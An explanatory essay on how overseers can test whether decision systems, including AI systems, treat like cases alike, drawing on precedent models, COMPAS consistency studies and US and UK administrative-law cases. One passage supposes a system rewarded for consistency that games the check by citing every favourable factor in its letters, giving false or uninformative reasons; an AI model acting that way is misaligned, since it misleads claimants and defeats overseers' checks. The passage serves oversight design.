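An overseer with a million letters to check might skip the list of features and use software to measure how similar the texts are. Researchers have tried this on Chinese court judgments. According to China Justice Observer (2020), China's Supreme People's Court began requiring judges in 2020 to search for earlier cases that are similar in "facts, issues, and the application of law", and to decide whether to follow them.

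*Does China Achieve the Goal of Treating Like Cases Alike?* (Chen, 2024) compared 523 judgments. Judgments with more similar facts had more similar reasoning, but neither kind of similarity correlated significantly with differences in sentencing. *Criminal Justice Theory, Empirical Study, Machine Learning and Judge Decision-Making* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2024) examined 5,081 robbery judgments and found that unequal treatment was more likely in cases with long prison terms.

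A larger study covered 5,839 robbery judgments and 12,243 theft judgments from 2018 to 2021. The researchers measured how similar the facts and the reasoning were in each pair of cases, using Relaxed Word Mover's Distance. This method calculates roughly how far the words of one text would have to move to reach those of the other on a map that places words with related meanings close together. The researchers also measured the numerical difference between the sentences imposed, and used regression to check whether each case had received equal treatment. Judges were consistent more often than not, but more so in their reasoning than in their sentencing, so a proper opinion sometimes came with an inconsistent sentence. Complex cases had more consistent reasoning than simple ones but less consistent sentencing.

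If that gap is real, it matters for AI rationales, because an overseer who read only the reasons would judge the AI too favourably. But we can't tell from the measurements how much of the gap is unfairness. Two robbery files may match almost word for word except that in one the victim lost an eye. The punishments ought to differ, but the software would count that difference as a failure to treat like cases alike. Similar reasoning is also weak evidence of shared principles, because courts use so many stock phrases.

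Measures of textual similarity can rate two judgments as very alike even when they convict the defendant of different crimes. Hu, Kong and colleagues (2026) give an example in *ChJGBench*, a test of how well language models write Chinese judgments. They compared a real judgment that convicted a man of entering a home and stealing property worth 1,010,674 yuan with a version that convicted him of obtaining 1 million yuan by fraud. The pair scored 0.70 out of 1 on a standard measure of overlapping word sequences and 0.91 on a measure of closeness in meaning. When Hu and colleagues scored the charge, the statutes cited, the disputed issues and the justification separately, the average was 0.125, with zero for the charge. They chose this single example to illustrate the problem, so it can't show how often such errors happen.

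Their own method avoids the error because they decided beforehand which elements matter in each kind of case, such as repeat offending in criminal cases and payments owed in civil ones. They had to make the same choice that Dwork and her colleagues left to whoever supplies d.

### Who decides for an AI system?

For the benefits office, the obvious test of relevance is the written rule, which lists four factors and specifies which way each one counts. A short delay is therefore relevant and a surname is not. This makes Cases A and B relevantly different, so the system may excuse the claimant in Case A and refuse the one in Case B. It may not do the reverse, because the claimant in Case A has everything in her favour that the claimant in Case B has, and a short delay as well. But the rule doesn't rank a hospital stay against an earlier late claim, so an overseer who used only the rule would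 have no objection to the two conflicting letters. The rule also doesn't settle whether a parent at a child's bedside in Case C has had a "hospital stay".

The overseer could fill these gaps with a more detailed list of factors. An auditor might specify that a hospital stay means at least one night as a patient and that a short delay means no more than 14 days. Software could then sort thousands of files in the same way. Under this list, the claimant in Case C has had no hospital stay. If the office meant to help people like her, the auditor will mark the system down for deciding correctly. And if the delay was 13 days in Case A and 15 in Case B, a difference of two days will determine which claimant is excused. The list will also omit a flood that closed every post office in the county, unless somebody thought to include it. Rigoni warns that researchers who encode cases by hand can rig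 the result. An overseer can too, and one who adds or drops a factor may be changing the office's policy without any authority.

The system's own earlier reasons lead to a different answer about the first two cases. In Case A it cited only the hospital stay. By that standard, the claimant in Case B is relevantly like the claimant in Case A, and the office owes him an explanation. Courts sometimes reason similarly. In *Grayscale* (2023), judges compared two kinds of bitcoin fund by the factors that the regulator itself had treated as relevant. This approach provides a ranking of factors that the written rule lacks, since each letter puts one factor above another.

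But a system would pass if it excused every claimant who had telephoned the office and wrote "because you telephoned" each time. In Case C, the system could read its own phrase "because of the hospital stay" broadly or narrowly, but it would then have to apply the same reading to the next parent.

No single source is enough. The written rule is the best source for which features may count, because the office has the authority to make it and claimants can read it. The system's letters show how it ranks those features. Borderline files also require the overseer's definitions, which the overseer should publish before testing begins, because anyone who picks the level of generality afterwards can usually get the answer they want. So in Case C, somebody at the office has to decide whether two weeks at a child's bedside count as a hospital stay.

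## How do past decisions and reasons constrain later ones?

Suppose the office has settled what counts as a hospital stay. It must still work out what it committed to when it excused the claimant in Case A "because of the hospital stay". It can hardly have promised to excuse everyone who has been in hospital, whatever else is in their file. But if it can drop the commitment whenever a new file is slightly different, the next claimant can't rely on the letter. Courts face the same problem with every precedent, and researchers in AI and law have developed fairly exact answers.

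### Follow or distinguish

When a precedent binds a court and its ratio covers the new case, the court must either follow the precedent or distinguish it. Some courts can also overrule a precedent, which is a separate power. To distinguish it, the court gives a narrower ruling that leaves the new case out. In *The Authority of Law* (1979), the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, building on work by A.W.B. Simpson, set out two limits on the power to distinguish. The new ruling must keep every factor in the old ratio, so a court may add conditions but not drop any. The new ruling must also support the earlier court's result.

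Imagine a new claimant, in Case D, who had a hospital stay but also an earlier late claim and a written warning, and whose delay was long. The office wants to refuse her. Its ruling in Case A was "excuse anybody who had a hospital stay", and it could rewrite that ruling in several ways to leave her out:

| New ruling: excuse anybody who had... | Keeps the hospital stay? | Still excuses the claimant in Case A? |
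|---|---|---|
| a hospital stay and no written warning | yes | yes |
| a short delay | no | yes |
| a hospital stay and no earlier late claim | yes | no |
| a hospital stay and a short delay | yes | yes |

The ruling about written warnings respects both limits and looks like ordinary legal reasoning. The ruling that requires both a hospital stay and a short delay respects them too, but it is more troubling because it would also let the office refuse the claimant in Case B, even though everything against him in his file was also present in Case A. The office would be telling one claimant that it excused her because of her hospital stay, and then telling the next that a hospital stay was never enough. The two best-known formal models of precedent disagree mainly about whether the office may do this.

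### Ranking the reasons

Both models describe cases by their factors. The practice goes back to HYPO, a program from the late 1980s. Van Woerkom's doctoral thesis, *A Fortiori Case-Based Reasoning* (2025), describes how HYPO produced arguments for either side of a trade secrets dispute. The program cited a precedent for one side, distinguished it for the other and then answered the distinction. The philosopher John Horty later used factors to define how precedents constrain a court. His reason model (2011) develops Lamond's idea that a precedent records a judgment about the balance of reasons.

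In the reason model a decision has three parts: the facts, the reason and the outcome. The facts are the set of factors in the file. The reason is a set of factors from the file that all favour the winning side. Write H for the hospital stay, S for the short delay, P for the earlier late claim and W for the written warning. Case A is then

({H, S, P}, {H}, excused)

A decision ranks its reason above the factors on the losing side of the file, so Case A ranks {H} above {P}. The ranking also extends to stronger reasons and weaker objections. As Liu, Lorini and colleagues (2022), in *Bridging Case-based Reasoning in Law and Reasoning about Classifiers*, define it, a decision with reason R and losing factors L ranks a reason U above an opposing reason V whenever

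R ⊆ U and V ⊆ L

where ⊆ means "is contained in". A case base, the set of decided cases against which someone checks a new decision, is inconsistent if it ranks each of two reasons above the other. The office may make a new decision only if adding it keeps the case base consistent.

Suppose the office refuses the claimant in Case B because of his earlier late claim. That decision is ({H, P}, {P}, refused), which ranks {P} above {H}. Case A ranks {H} above {P}, so the two decisions contradict each other. The earlier late claim is the only factor against him, so the office can't cite a different reason for refusing and has to excuse him.

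In Case D, the file is {H, P, W}. If the office refuses the claimant because of the written warning, it ranks {W} above {H}. This distinction is permitted because it doesn't contradict Case A, where the claimant had no warning. But if the office refuses her because of the earlier late claim, it contradicts Case A, just as it did in Case B. So the office may refuse her, but only because of the warning, and an overseer who looked only at outcomes would not notice if it gave the wrong reason.

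An overseer can find these contradictions without writing out any rankings. Van Woerkom proves that a case base is inconsistent exactly when it contains two decisions with opposite outcomes and the reasons cited for each also appear in the other's file. The hospital stay cited in Case A is also in Case B's file, and the earlier late claim cited in Case B is also in Case A's, so those two letters clash. The written warning isn't in Case A's file, so citing it in Case D causes no clash.

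Citing the warning, though, commits the office to refusing the next claimant if she also has a hospital stay, a warning and a long delay. The office could excuse someone with a hospital stay and a warning only by pointing to something new in her favour, such as a short delay. This constraint is a precise version of the standard's requirement that a system keep treating a difference as relevant once it has relied on it. The office could have bound itself less by refusing Case D because of the earlier late claim and the warning together. It would then still be free to excuse somebody who had been in hospital and had a warning but no earlier late claim.

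The model leaves many cases open. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a court rules for the owner of a trade secret because a competitor obtained it by deceit, even though the information was available elsewhere and the owner had disclosed it to outsiders. If another competitor uses deceit to get information that is available elsewhere, the court must rule for the owner again. But if a competitor bribes an employee for the secret of a product that anybody could reverse-engineer, the court may rule either way, because it has never weighed those two factors against each other.

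### Why the limits are what they are

Raz's limits need some justification, because they make a court keep the old factors and the old result even when it thinks it can improve the ruling. In *Constraint and Freedom in the Common Law*, Horty argues that courts are building a shared ranking of reasons, case by case. He shows that a model in which courts narrow old rules is equivalent to one in which they rank reasons. On this view, the limits stop a later court from contradicting the ranking earlier courts built.

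The equivalence depends on how courts narrow a rule. In Horty's version, they add an exception for the reason that prevails in the new case, such as "unless the claimant had a written warning". The condition "only if the delay was short" isn't such an exception, because the absence of a short delay is not on the office's list of factors against a claimant, so the office can't cite it as a reason for refusing anybody. The reason model therefore rules out a refusal in Case B that Raz's two limits, read literally, would allow.

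The office could avoid this constraint by adding "long delay" to its list as a factor against the claimant. Case B would then contain a factor that Case A did not, so the office could distinguish it in the usual way. Whether the claimant can win therefore depends on this small change to the list.

### Outcomes without reasons

The other model, which Horty calls the result model, ignores stated reasons. It requires only a fortiori consistency, which means that a new case must get the same outcome as a decided one if it is at least as strong for the side that won. It is at least as strong if it has every factor that favoured that side in the old case and no opposing factor that the old case lacked.

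Under the result model, Case A ranks only {H, S} above {P}. The claimant in Case B had no short delay, so his case is weaker and the office may refuse him.

A past decision constrains more later ones when its stated reason counts as well as its outcome. The four factors can combine into 16 files. If an overseer looks only at the outcome of Case A, the case settles two of them: those with a hospital stay and a short delay, with or without an earlier late claim. If the overseer also counts the reason "because of the hospital stay", Case A settles four, since the length of the delay no longer matters.

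The narrower the reason for a decision, the less it adds to the constraint the outcome already places on later decisions. If the letter in Case A had read "because of the hospital stay and the short delay", it would have settled only the two files that the outcome settles by itself. Liu and colleagues treat the result model as a special case of the reason model, in which every decision cites everything in the winner's favour.

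Van Woerkom converts one model into the other by crossing out any factor on the winning side that the reason didn't mention, then applying the result model to what is left. In Case A this crosses out the short delay, leaving a hospital stay and an earlier late claim, which are exactly the factors in Case B. Judged by their stated reasons, the two letters therefore gave opposite answers to the same file. The method also lets software that was written to check outcomes check reasons as well.

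A system that tries to avoid contradicting itself, or whose developer rewards it for consistency, can abuse this by citing every favourable factor in every letter. Only the outcomes of its past decisions would then constrain later ones. Such letters would be less useful to claimants, who could no longer tell which factors mattered. They could also be false, if the hospital stay alone would have been enough. An overseer who checks rationales for contradictions should therefore also check whether they are getting longer.

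### Features that come in degrees

A factor is either present or absent, so it can't represent how many days a delay lasted. Horty's later work (2019) therefore replaces factors with dimensions, which are features with ordered values. One case is at least as strong as another for a given outcome if it is at least as strong for that outcome on every dimension.

Suppose the office excuses somebody who filed 20 days late and had two earlier late claims. It must then excuse somebody who files 12 days late and has one earlier late claim, if nothing else differs. It has made no commitment about a claimant who files 12 days late but has three earlier late claims, because her case is stronger on one dimension and weaker on the other. Nobody has to choose a cut-off. And because each dimension has a direction, a difference that helps a claimant can't become a reason for refusing her, as it could with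 measures of distance.

Outcomes can come in degrees too. Suppose a tool rates people's risk of reoffending from 1 to 10. It gives a 5 to a 30-year-old woman with one earlier offence and an 8 to a 20-year-old man with four. If it treats youth, earlier offences and being male as signs of higher risk, it must give a 25-year-old woman with two earlier offences a score from 5 to 8.

### When the record already contradicts itself

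Liu and colleagues define the constraint for a case base that starts out consistent. If the office has already sent both letters, its case base is inconsistent, and no later decision can remove the contradiction. A yes-or-no test for consistency would therefore fail every new decision, however sensible.

Courts also contradict themselves. Di Florio, Dong and Rotolo (2025), in *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models*, give another trade-secret example. In one case, an owner who took security measures wins, even though she told outsiders the secret and competitors could have reverse-engineered the product. In another, an owner who took security measures loses, even though a competitor deceived him and his only weakness was that the product could be reverse-engineered. The owner who lost had the stronger case. If a third owner's case combines all four factors, the first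 precedent requires the court to rule for her and the second against her.

Di Florio and colleagues resolve conflicts between precedents by looking at which court decided each case and when. They set aside a decision if it came from a court with no authority over the present court, or if a court with the power to overrule it has since done so. If the remaining precedents still conflict, the more recent decision of the higher court prevails.

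A benefits office could adopt the rule about authority by letting a supervisor's ruling outrank the system's own letters. The rule about time is riskier, because if the latest letter always prevailed, the system could escape any earlier reason by contradicting it once. In the legal version, a court can overrule itself only if its own decisions don't bind it, so an overseer could deny the system that power by treating its letters as binding on it. If two letters conflict and no supervisor has reviewed either, the overseer could set both aside and check new decisions against the rest of the record. This would at least stop one old mistake from making the whole test useless.

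An overseer can also stop asking whether a record is consistent and measure how consistent it is.

### Measuring consistency in COMPAS

The result model doesn't need stated reasons, so people can use it to check systems that give none. *A Case-Based-Reasoning Analysis of the COMPAS Dataset* (van Woerkom, Grossi and colleagues, 2024) applies it to COMPAS, a commercial program that US agencies use to score people's risk of reoffending. The dataset comes from ProPublica, a news organisation that obtained scores from 2013 and 2014 for people in Broward County, Florida, and published them with an accusation of racial bias. Van Woerkom and colleagues think the accusation rests on a flawed analysis, but researchers still use the data.

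The study treated each person as a decided case. A person's score is inconsistent if somebody who looks no riskier on any dimension got a higher score, or if somebody who looks at least as risky on every dimension got a lower one. The consistency percentage is the share of people whose scores have no such conflict.

Van Woerkom and colleagues tested the consistency of the three main COMPAS scores, which rate the risk of general reoffending, violent reoffending and failing to appear in court. They compared 11,671 records by age, age at first arrest, sex, number of earlier offences and whether the person had a partner. When they set the directions by hand, the raw scores were 0% consistent for all three risks. Grouping the scores into low, medium and high raised consistency only to between 3% and 7%.

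This doesn't show that COMPAS treats similar people differently, because ProPublica's data leave out much of what COMPAS uses. According to *Validation of the COMPAS at the Bernalillo County Metropolitan Detention Center*, the violence score has five inputs: current age, age at first arrest, history of violence, history of noncompliance, and problems with work or education. ProPublica's data lacked the scales for the last three. Two people who look alike in the data may therefore have had quite different inputs.

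Van Woerkom's thesis, a year later, makes this explanation more convincing. He proves that a generalized linear model, which adds up weighted inputs and puts the total through a function that only rises or only falls, is 100% consistent whenever the checker has all the inputs and knows which way each one moves the score. The makers of COMPAS have said that its scores come from regression models of this kind. He then repeated the check with a fuller version of the data and still found 0% consistency for all three raw scores. Either important inputs are still missing or the program doesn't work as its makers have described. Van Woerkom thinks missing inputs are more likely, though other researchers have argued that the scores depend on age in a more complicated way.

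The second finding was that consistency was much higher for the program's recommended level of supervision, from 1 to 4, which depends mainly on its risk scores. The inputs here were more or less complete. Consistency was 84% when van Woerkom and colleagues used raw risk scores as inputs, and 100% when they used decile scores. A decile score, from 1 to 10, shows where a raw score falls among those of a comparison group.

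The jump to 100% should have been impossible. Grouping nearby scores makes more people comparable, which creates more chances for conflict, so consistency should stay the same or fall. The problem was visible in one pair of men, whose decile scores reversed the order of their raw scores. The first had a raw score of 0.14 for general reoffending and a decile score of 7, while the second had a raw score of 0.11 and a decile score of 8.

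This led to the third finding, that no single table could have converted all the raw scores into deciles. The conversion was 100% consistent for violence, 47% for failing to appear and 23% for general reoffending. In 2024 van Woerkom and colleagues called the inconsistency an error in the dataset and listed several possible causes.

In the thesis, Van Woerkom offers a different explanation, that COMPAS probably used several comparison groups. He linked any two people whose conversions could not have come from the same table, then used an algorithm to sort people into groups that contained no linked pairs. One group was enough for the violence scores, but the other two scores needed three each. Some of the groups were more than 99.5% male, although the algorithm had no information about sex, so he thinks it likely that COMPAS compared some men only with other men. Grouping by sex can't fully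 explain the odd pair, though, because both people in it were men.

In the thesis, the supervision levels were 81% consistent with raw scores and again 100% consistent with deciles. A New York manual for COMPAS suggests an explanation, since the method it gives for computing the levels matches the Broward data. If the program computed the levels from deciles, the levels would be consistent with the deciles even where the deciles were inconsistent with the raw scores.

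So the check was poor at grading COMPAS but good at finding gaps in the data. It pointed to missing inputs in one place and undisclosed comparison groups in another. Many researchers had compared people's decile scores without knowing about these groups, so they were comparing numbers on different scales.

### What the percentage depends on

A few unusual cases can sharply lower the percentage of consistent cases. In *A Fortiori Case-Based Reasoning* (2024), a journal article with nearly the same title as the thesis, van Woerkom and colleagues tested the consistency of actual reoffending in the Broward data, rather than of COMPAS's predictions. Only 8.1% of 5,873 cases were consistent. One 23-year-old man had 11 earlier offences but did not reoffend. By a fortiori reasoning, nobody who looked less risky than him should have reoffended, but 1,765 such people did. That inconsistency is not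 a fault, since nobody expects human behaviour to follow this rule. But the same arithmetic would apply to a benefits office. If it refused one very strong claim by mistake, that refusal could conflict with thousands of sound decisions to excuse people with weaker claims.

A high consistency percentage can mislead too. On a dataset of fictional phone customers, van Woerkom and colleagues raised consistency from 59.2% to 95.6% by changing how they assigned directions. They took this as evidence for the new method. But the number of cases whose outcome no other case required also rose, from 1,259 to 6,009 out of 7,010. This suggests that far fewer customers were comparable with one another, which leaves fewer opportunities for conflict. An overseer should therefore ask how many comparisons a percentage is based on.

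The models also assume that each feature favours the same outcome regardless of the other features. Van Woerkom and colleagues repeat an example from Prakken and Sartor in which heat and rain may each be a reason not to go jogging, but rain on a hot day may be a reason to go. A test that ignores such interactions would make a system that accounts for them look inconsistent.

Even where features do act independently, somebody has to decide which way each one points. Van Woerkom and colleagues tried three methods on the supervision levels. They assigned the directions by hand, used correlations between each risk score and the level, and used a linear regression that considered all the risk scores together:

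| Method of assigning directions | Raw scores | Decile scores | Low, medium or high |
|---|---|---|---|
| By hand | 84% | 100% | 72% |
| Correlation | 84% | 100% | 72% |
| Linear regression | 82% | 22% | 0% |

With decile scores as inputs, the same supervision levels were perfectly consistent or mostly inconsistent depending on the method. The regression probably gave at least one risk score the wrong direction, which can happen when inputs overlap this much. The mistake is easy to spot here because a higher risk of reoffending should not lead to less supervision.

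To test whether a system's decisions are consistent with its earlier ones, an overseer must know whether each factor counts for or against a claimant. A benefits office can take this from its written rule, which specifies that an earlier late claim counts against a claimant. If an overseer has to infer it from the system's own decisions, a system that has always treated hospital stays as a reason to refuse people could get a perfect score. The test can't reveal this error, which would be harder to spot in a system with hundreds of inputs.

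## When do courts treat an agency's inconsistency as arbitrary?

A court reviewing an agency's decision has the decision, the agency's stated reasons, the law the agency was applying and whatever earlier decisions the challenger has found. It doesn't have a table of factors with a direction for each one, and it doesn't calculate a consistency percentage. American courts have still worked out a fairly definite method for deciding when two decisions are too inconsistent to stand, and the method depends heavily on how the agency explained them.

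Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, a federal court must set aside agency action that is "arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion" or otherwise unlawful. In what lawyers call arbitrary and capricious review, the court asks whether the decision was reasonable and whether the agency reasonably explained it. The court may not substitute its own policy for the agency's. A judge who thinks a regulator is too cautious about cryptocurrency must set that opinion aside, but she can still ask whether the regulator's reasons for one decision are consistent with its reasons for another.

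### Two kinds of bitcoin fund

In spring 2022 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, let stock exchanges list two funds that held bitcoin futures. These are contracts to buy or sell bitcoin at a set price on a later date. The SEC then refused to let an exchange list a fund, run by the company Grayscale, that held bitcoin itself. Without a listing, the fund's shares sold for as much as 30% less than the bitcoin behind them, and Grayscale estimated that this cost its investors more than $4 billion.

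In *Grayscale Investments, LLC v. Securities and Exchange Commission*, Rao (2023), writing for the D.C. Circuit, asked whether Grayscale's fund was similar to the approved funds "across the relevant regulatory factors" and, if so, whether the SEC had adequately explained why it treated them differently.

The SEC's stated concern was fraud and manipulation, so the relevant factors were those that affected whether anyone would detect it. Grayscale showed that bitcoin prices and bitcoin futures prices were 99.9% correlated, which the SEC did not dispute. The exchanges that wanted to list the funds also had identical agreements to share surveillance with the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME), where the futures trade. The court found the funds materially similar, even though one owned bitcoin and the others owned futures contracts, a difference the SEC thought was decisive.

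The SEC's explanation relied on a two-part test. The first part asked whether somebody trying to manipulate the fund would probably have to trade on the CME, where the surveillance would catch them. The SEC decided that Grayscale had not shown this, but it had excused the futures funds from showing it because everything they owned was traded on the CME. When it approved those funds, however, the SEC had also said that the CME's surveillance could detect manipulation attempted in other markets. It never explained why that surveillance would fail to detect such manipulation when it targeted Grayscale's fund.

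The SEC's treatment of evidence on whether futures prices tend to move before or after bitcoin prices was especially hard to defend. It called this evidence "central" in Grayscale's case, after calling it "unnecessary" in the futures cases.

The second part of the test was whether trading in the fund was likely to become the main influence on futures prices. The SEC had approved the futures funds because the futures market had grown so much that a single fund was unlikely to dominate it. Trading rose from $737 million in December 2017 to $44.6 billion in December 2021. This growth did not depend on which fund was applying, so in the terms of the reason model, the SEC's reason for approving the earlier funds was also present in Grayscale's file.

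The SEC did point to one feature particular to Grayscale, its size. The fund had about $30 billion in assets, while the futures market had only about $1.7 billion in open contracts. But Grayscale owned no futures, so it could affect their price only by affecting the price of bitcoin, and it held just 3.4% of all bitcoin. The SEC did not suggest that this share was enough to dominate the bitcoin market.

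The explanation failed on both parts of the test, and the court vacated the SEC's order. Its method can be set out as steps:

1. The challenger finds an earlier decision in which the agency applied the same rule and reached a different result.
2. The challenger shows that the two cases are similar in the respects that matter under that rule.
3. The court looks in the agency's decision for an explanation of the different results.
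4. The court checks whether the difference is relevant to the rule, whether the evidence supports it and whether it really separates the two cases.
5. If the explanation fails, the court vacates the decision and the agency has to decide again.

This works much like a burden of proof that passes from the challenger to the agency, though Rao doesn't describe it that way. Once Grayscale had shown that the funds were similar, the SEC could lose just for failing to explain adequately why it had treated them differently.

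Courts can't always easily separate checking an agency's explanation from second-guessing it. The SEC had objected that a correlation between two prices doesn't prove that manipulating one would affect the other. Rao accepted the general principle but replied that futures prices are derived from bitcoin prices, so a correlation this close was at least strong evidence of causation. That reply was partly a judgment about finance, but it stayed within the court's role because the SEC hadn't offered any other explanation for the correlation.

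### When an agency changes its mind

The SEC never claimed to have changed its policy between its decisions on the futures funds and Grayscale. If it had, the court would have asked different questions, because agencies are allowed to change their policies.

The leading case concerns swearing on television. For years the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American broadcasting, had generally tolerated a single swear word used only for emphasis. In 2004, after the singer Bono swore in delight at an awards ceremony, it ruled that even one could be indecent. It acknowledged that earlier decisions had indicated otherwise and declared them "no longer good law". It then applied the new policy to two Fox network broadcasts that predated it, but penalised no one.

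In *FCC v. Fox Television Stations*, the U.S. Supreme Court (2009) held that an agency changing its policy need not prove that its new reasons are better than its old ones. The Court rejected a federal appeals court's demand that the FCC explain why its original reasons were no longer decisive and why the new policy served the law at least as well as the old one. An agency must still show that it knows it is changing position, and it may not depart from a policy silently or ignore rules that are still in force. It must also have good reasons for the new policy. It owes a fuller explanation if the new policy contradicts its own earlier findings of fact, or if people have seriously relied on the old policy.

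This standard is generous, but the SEC would still have lost under it. The FCC changed its policy for every broadcaster, whereas the SEC was applying two versions of its test at once, a lenient one for futures funds and a strict one for bitcoin funds.

An agency also can't change a position it never took. Most of the U.S. Supreme Court's opinion in *FDA v. Wages and White Lion Investments, LLC* (2025) is about whether the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had taken one. The companies in the case needed the FDA's permission to sell their dessert-, candy- and fruit-flavoured e-cigarette liquids. The agency had published guidance and given presentations about what applications should contain. When it rejected the companies' applications, they complained that it had applied stricter requirements than it had announced, and the full Fifth Circuit, another federal appeals court, agreed.

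The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed on three points. The companies argued that the FDA had promised not to insist on any particular kind of study, then rejected their applications for lacking clinical trials or long-term studies. The Court read the guidance as allowing other evidence if it was rigorous, and the FDA had found that the companies' evidence was not. The companies also argued that the FDA had never told them to compare their flavours with tobacco flavour. The Court acknowledged that no document said this explicitly, but thought the requirement followed from guidance that stressed comparisons between products and raised concerns about sweet flavours. It also noted that the companies' own applications included such comparisons.

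The third point was about devices. The FDA's 2020 guidance had concentrated on e-cigarettes with cartridges, and these companies sold liquid for refillable ones. The Court found that the FDA had not promised to leave other devices alone. Even if the FDA had changed its position, it had a good reason, because young people had moved from flavoured cartridges to flavoured disposables. This suggested that the flavour attracted them whatever the device.

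The Court said of the FDA's advice on evidence that "it is hard to find in all this verbiage any specific commitments". This vagueness helped the FDA against the companies, because an agency that commits to very little can't easily contradict itself. The change-in-position doctrine therefore does little to protect people from vague guidance. The Court did not decide whether the doctrine applies to nonbinding guidance at all, since both sides had assumed that it does.

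### Reasons that come too late

In *Westar*, the judges refused to consider a reason that the agency's lawyer first offered at the hearing. The rule they applied comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Chenery Corp.* (1943), which was also a dispute about unequal treatment. While the SEC was considering plans to reorganise a utility company, the company's managers bought some of its preferred shares. The SEC let the other preferred shareholders exchange their shares for shares in the new company, but made the managers give theirs up at cost plus interest because it believed that court decisions about the duties of company directors required this. The Supreme Court found that those decisions didn't require it, and refused to uphold the order on any other ground.

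The SEC reconsidered and treated the managers exactly as it had before, this time relying on the statute and on its own experience of how managers can exploit a reorganisation. The managers lost when the case returned to the U.S. Supreme Court in 1947. The Court explained that its earlier decision had rejected only the SEC's reasons. The SEC's mistake had not given the managers a right to equal treatment.

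The same opinion gives two justifications for holding agencies to their original reasons. Congress gave the decision to the agency, so a court that supplies a better reason is doing the agency's job. Also, a court shouldn't have "to guess at the theory underlying the agency's action" before judging it. Courts are less strict with other institutions. *The Constitutional Foundations of Chenery* points out that courts regularly uphold statutes on grounds that Congress never stated, and that an appeals court may affirm a lower court that reached the right result for the wrong reason.

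The rule also promotes consistency, because a difference between two cases can justify treating them differently only if it was part of the agency's reasoning when it decided. A lawyer defending the agency has both files, plenty of time and a strong incentive to find a difference. If courts accepted whatever she found, an agency would hardly ever lose a case like *Grayscale*.

A later official can't add new reasons either, unless she makes a new decision. In 2017 Duke, the acting Secretary of Homeland Security, ended DACA, a programme that protected immigrants who had arrived in the United States as children without legal status from deportation for renewable two-year periods. It also made them eligible for benefits such as permission to work. Duke's memorandum relied on the Attorney General's conclusion that the programme was illegal. Nine months later her successor, Nielsen, defended the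 decision in a second memorandum. In *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of University of California* (2020), the majority of the U.S. Supreme Court held that Nielsen could either explain Duke's original reasons more fully or make a new decision with new reasons. She had chosen to explain the original decision, but most of her reasons were new, so the Court didn't consider them.

That left Duke's memorandum, and the majority found that she had justified only half of her decision in it. The Attorney General's legal objection concerned the benefits, so it didn't justify ending the protection from deportation. The U.S. Supreme Court compared this to a mistake by the government's road safety agency in the early 1980s. The agency had required new cars to have either airbags or automatic seatbelts, then dropped the whole requirement because it decided the seatbelts wouldn't work, which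 didn't justify giving up on airbags. Duke had also failed to consider the people who had started degrees, careers and businesses in reliance on DACA. The department could decide that other concerns outweighed theirs, but it had to consider theirs first.

Sometimes an agency admits a mistake but argues that it made no difference. The FDA had told e-cigarette companies that their plans for keeping products away from young people would be "critical", then decided "for the sake of efficiency" not to evaluate the plans. By the time *Wages* reached the Supreme Court, the FDA no longer disputed that this change was unlawful. It pointed out that it had since read practically identical plans from other companies and rejected their applications too. The agency used these like cases as evidence that it would have rejected the applications in *Wages* anyway.

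The Court didn't decide whether this argument works and sent the question back to the Fifth Circuit. It thought the Fifth Circuit had been too strict in treating a mistake as harmless only when the law would have forced the agency to reach the same result. But it also suspected that the FDA's test was too lenient, and noted that the FDA had found no Supreme Court decision accepting this kind of proof.

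### Equal treatment in English law

English courts start from a different position, at least officially. In 2008 the Office of Fair Trading, which then enforced competition law in the United Kingdom, was investigating price-fixing in the tobacco market. Several companies agreed to admit wrongdoing in return for smaller penalties. When one of them, TM Retail, asked about appeals, the Office assured it that it would benefit if other companies appealed successfully, even if it didn't appeal itself. Six companies later appealed and won, and the Office repaid TM Retail's penalty. Gallaher, which had made the same kind of agreement but had never asked for or received an assurance, wanted its money back too, but the Office refused.

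The Court of Appeal sided with Gallaher because it held that the Office had a duty to treat the companies equally. The UK Supreme Court unanimously reversed that decision in *R (Gallaher Group Ltd) v The Competition and Markets Authority* (2018). Lord Carnwath, who gave the main judgment, held that domestic administrative law has no distinct principle of equal treatment. Consistency is generally desirable but not an absolute rule. A claimant who complains of inconsistency must usually argue that the decision was irrational, or that the authority had given her a legitimate expectation of something better.

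The case is closer to *Grayscale* than it looks. American courts don't treat inconsistency as a wrong in its own right either, but as one way for a decision to be arbitrary and capricious. The Office could also point to a real difference between TM Retail and Gallaher. TM Retail had apparently relied on the assurance when it chose not to appeal, so if the Office had gone back on its word, the company would have had a strong case for appealing late. Gallaher had knowingly taken the risk that others would appeal and win. Lord Carnwath said that the result would be the same whether the test was rationality or "objective justification", and an American court might well have accepted the Office's explanation too.

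The judges were also reluctant to make the Office repeat a mistake. Lord Sumption thought the Office had erred by giving the assurance to TM Retail, not by failing to give it to Gallaher. Lord Briggs added that when an authority must either repeat an error or treat people unequally, it may choose between them, provided it acts lawfully and rationally. Peters takes a similar view of how the clerk who wrongly recorded one bar exam as a pass should treat the next candidate.

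*Consistency as a free-standing principle of administrative law?* (2018), a post on the legal blog Public Law for Everyone, accepts that the result was defensible but criticises the reasoning. The court worried, among other things, that judges may be badly placed to decide which differences justify unequal treatment, yet Lord Carnwath decided that question about TM Retail with some confidence. The post also argues that rationality is so vague a standard that judges can end up following their instincts. A separate principle of consistency would let courts develop more predictable rules, for example about when a practice is settled enough that departing from it needs a justification. In *Mandalia* (2015), three years before *Gallaher*, Lord Wilson had described a "free-standing" principle that public bodies should deal consistently with the public.

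### Many officials, one agency

The SEC's commissioners could be expected to remember what they had approved a few months earlier, but many agencies divide many similar cases among officials who may never see one another's decisions.

English courts have tolerated a good deal of inconsistency in that situation. Perry (2023), in *Consistency in Administrative Law*, describes two men, Robinson and Hickey, who each spent 18 years in prison for the same murder before it emerged that the police had fabricated evidence. Both were entitled to compensation, and the law required an assessor to take their other convictions into account. Robinson's assessor deducted 10% for his long criminal record, while Hickey's deducted 25%, although Hickey's record was no worse.

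The trial judge in *O'Brien v Independent Assessor* thought it beyond dispute that a single assessor would not have made such different deductions. But he upheld Hickey's deduction because he thought it reasonable when considered by itself. Hickey lost at every level. In the House of Lords, Lord Bingham held that the second assessor was not bound to follow an award he considered wrong, and added that in his opinion the assessor was not even entitled to follow it.

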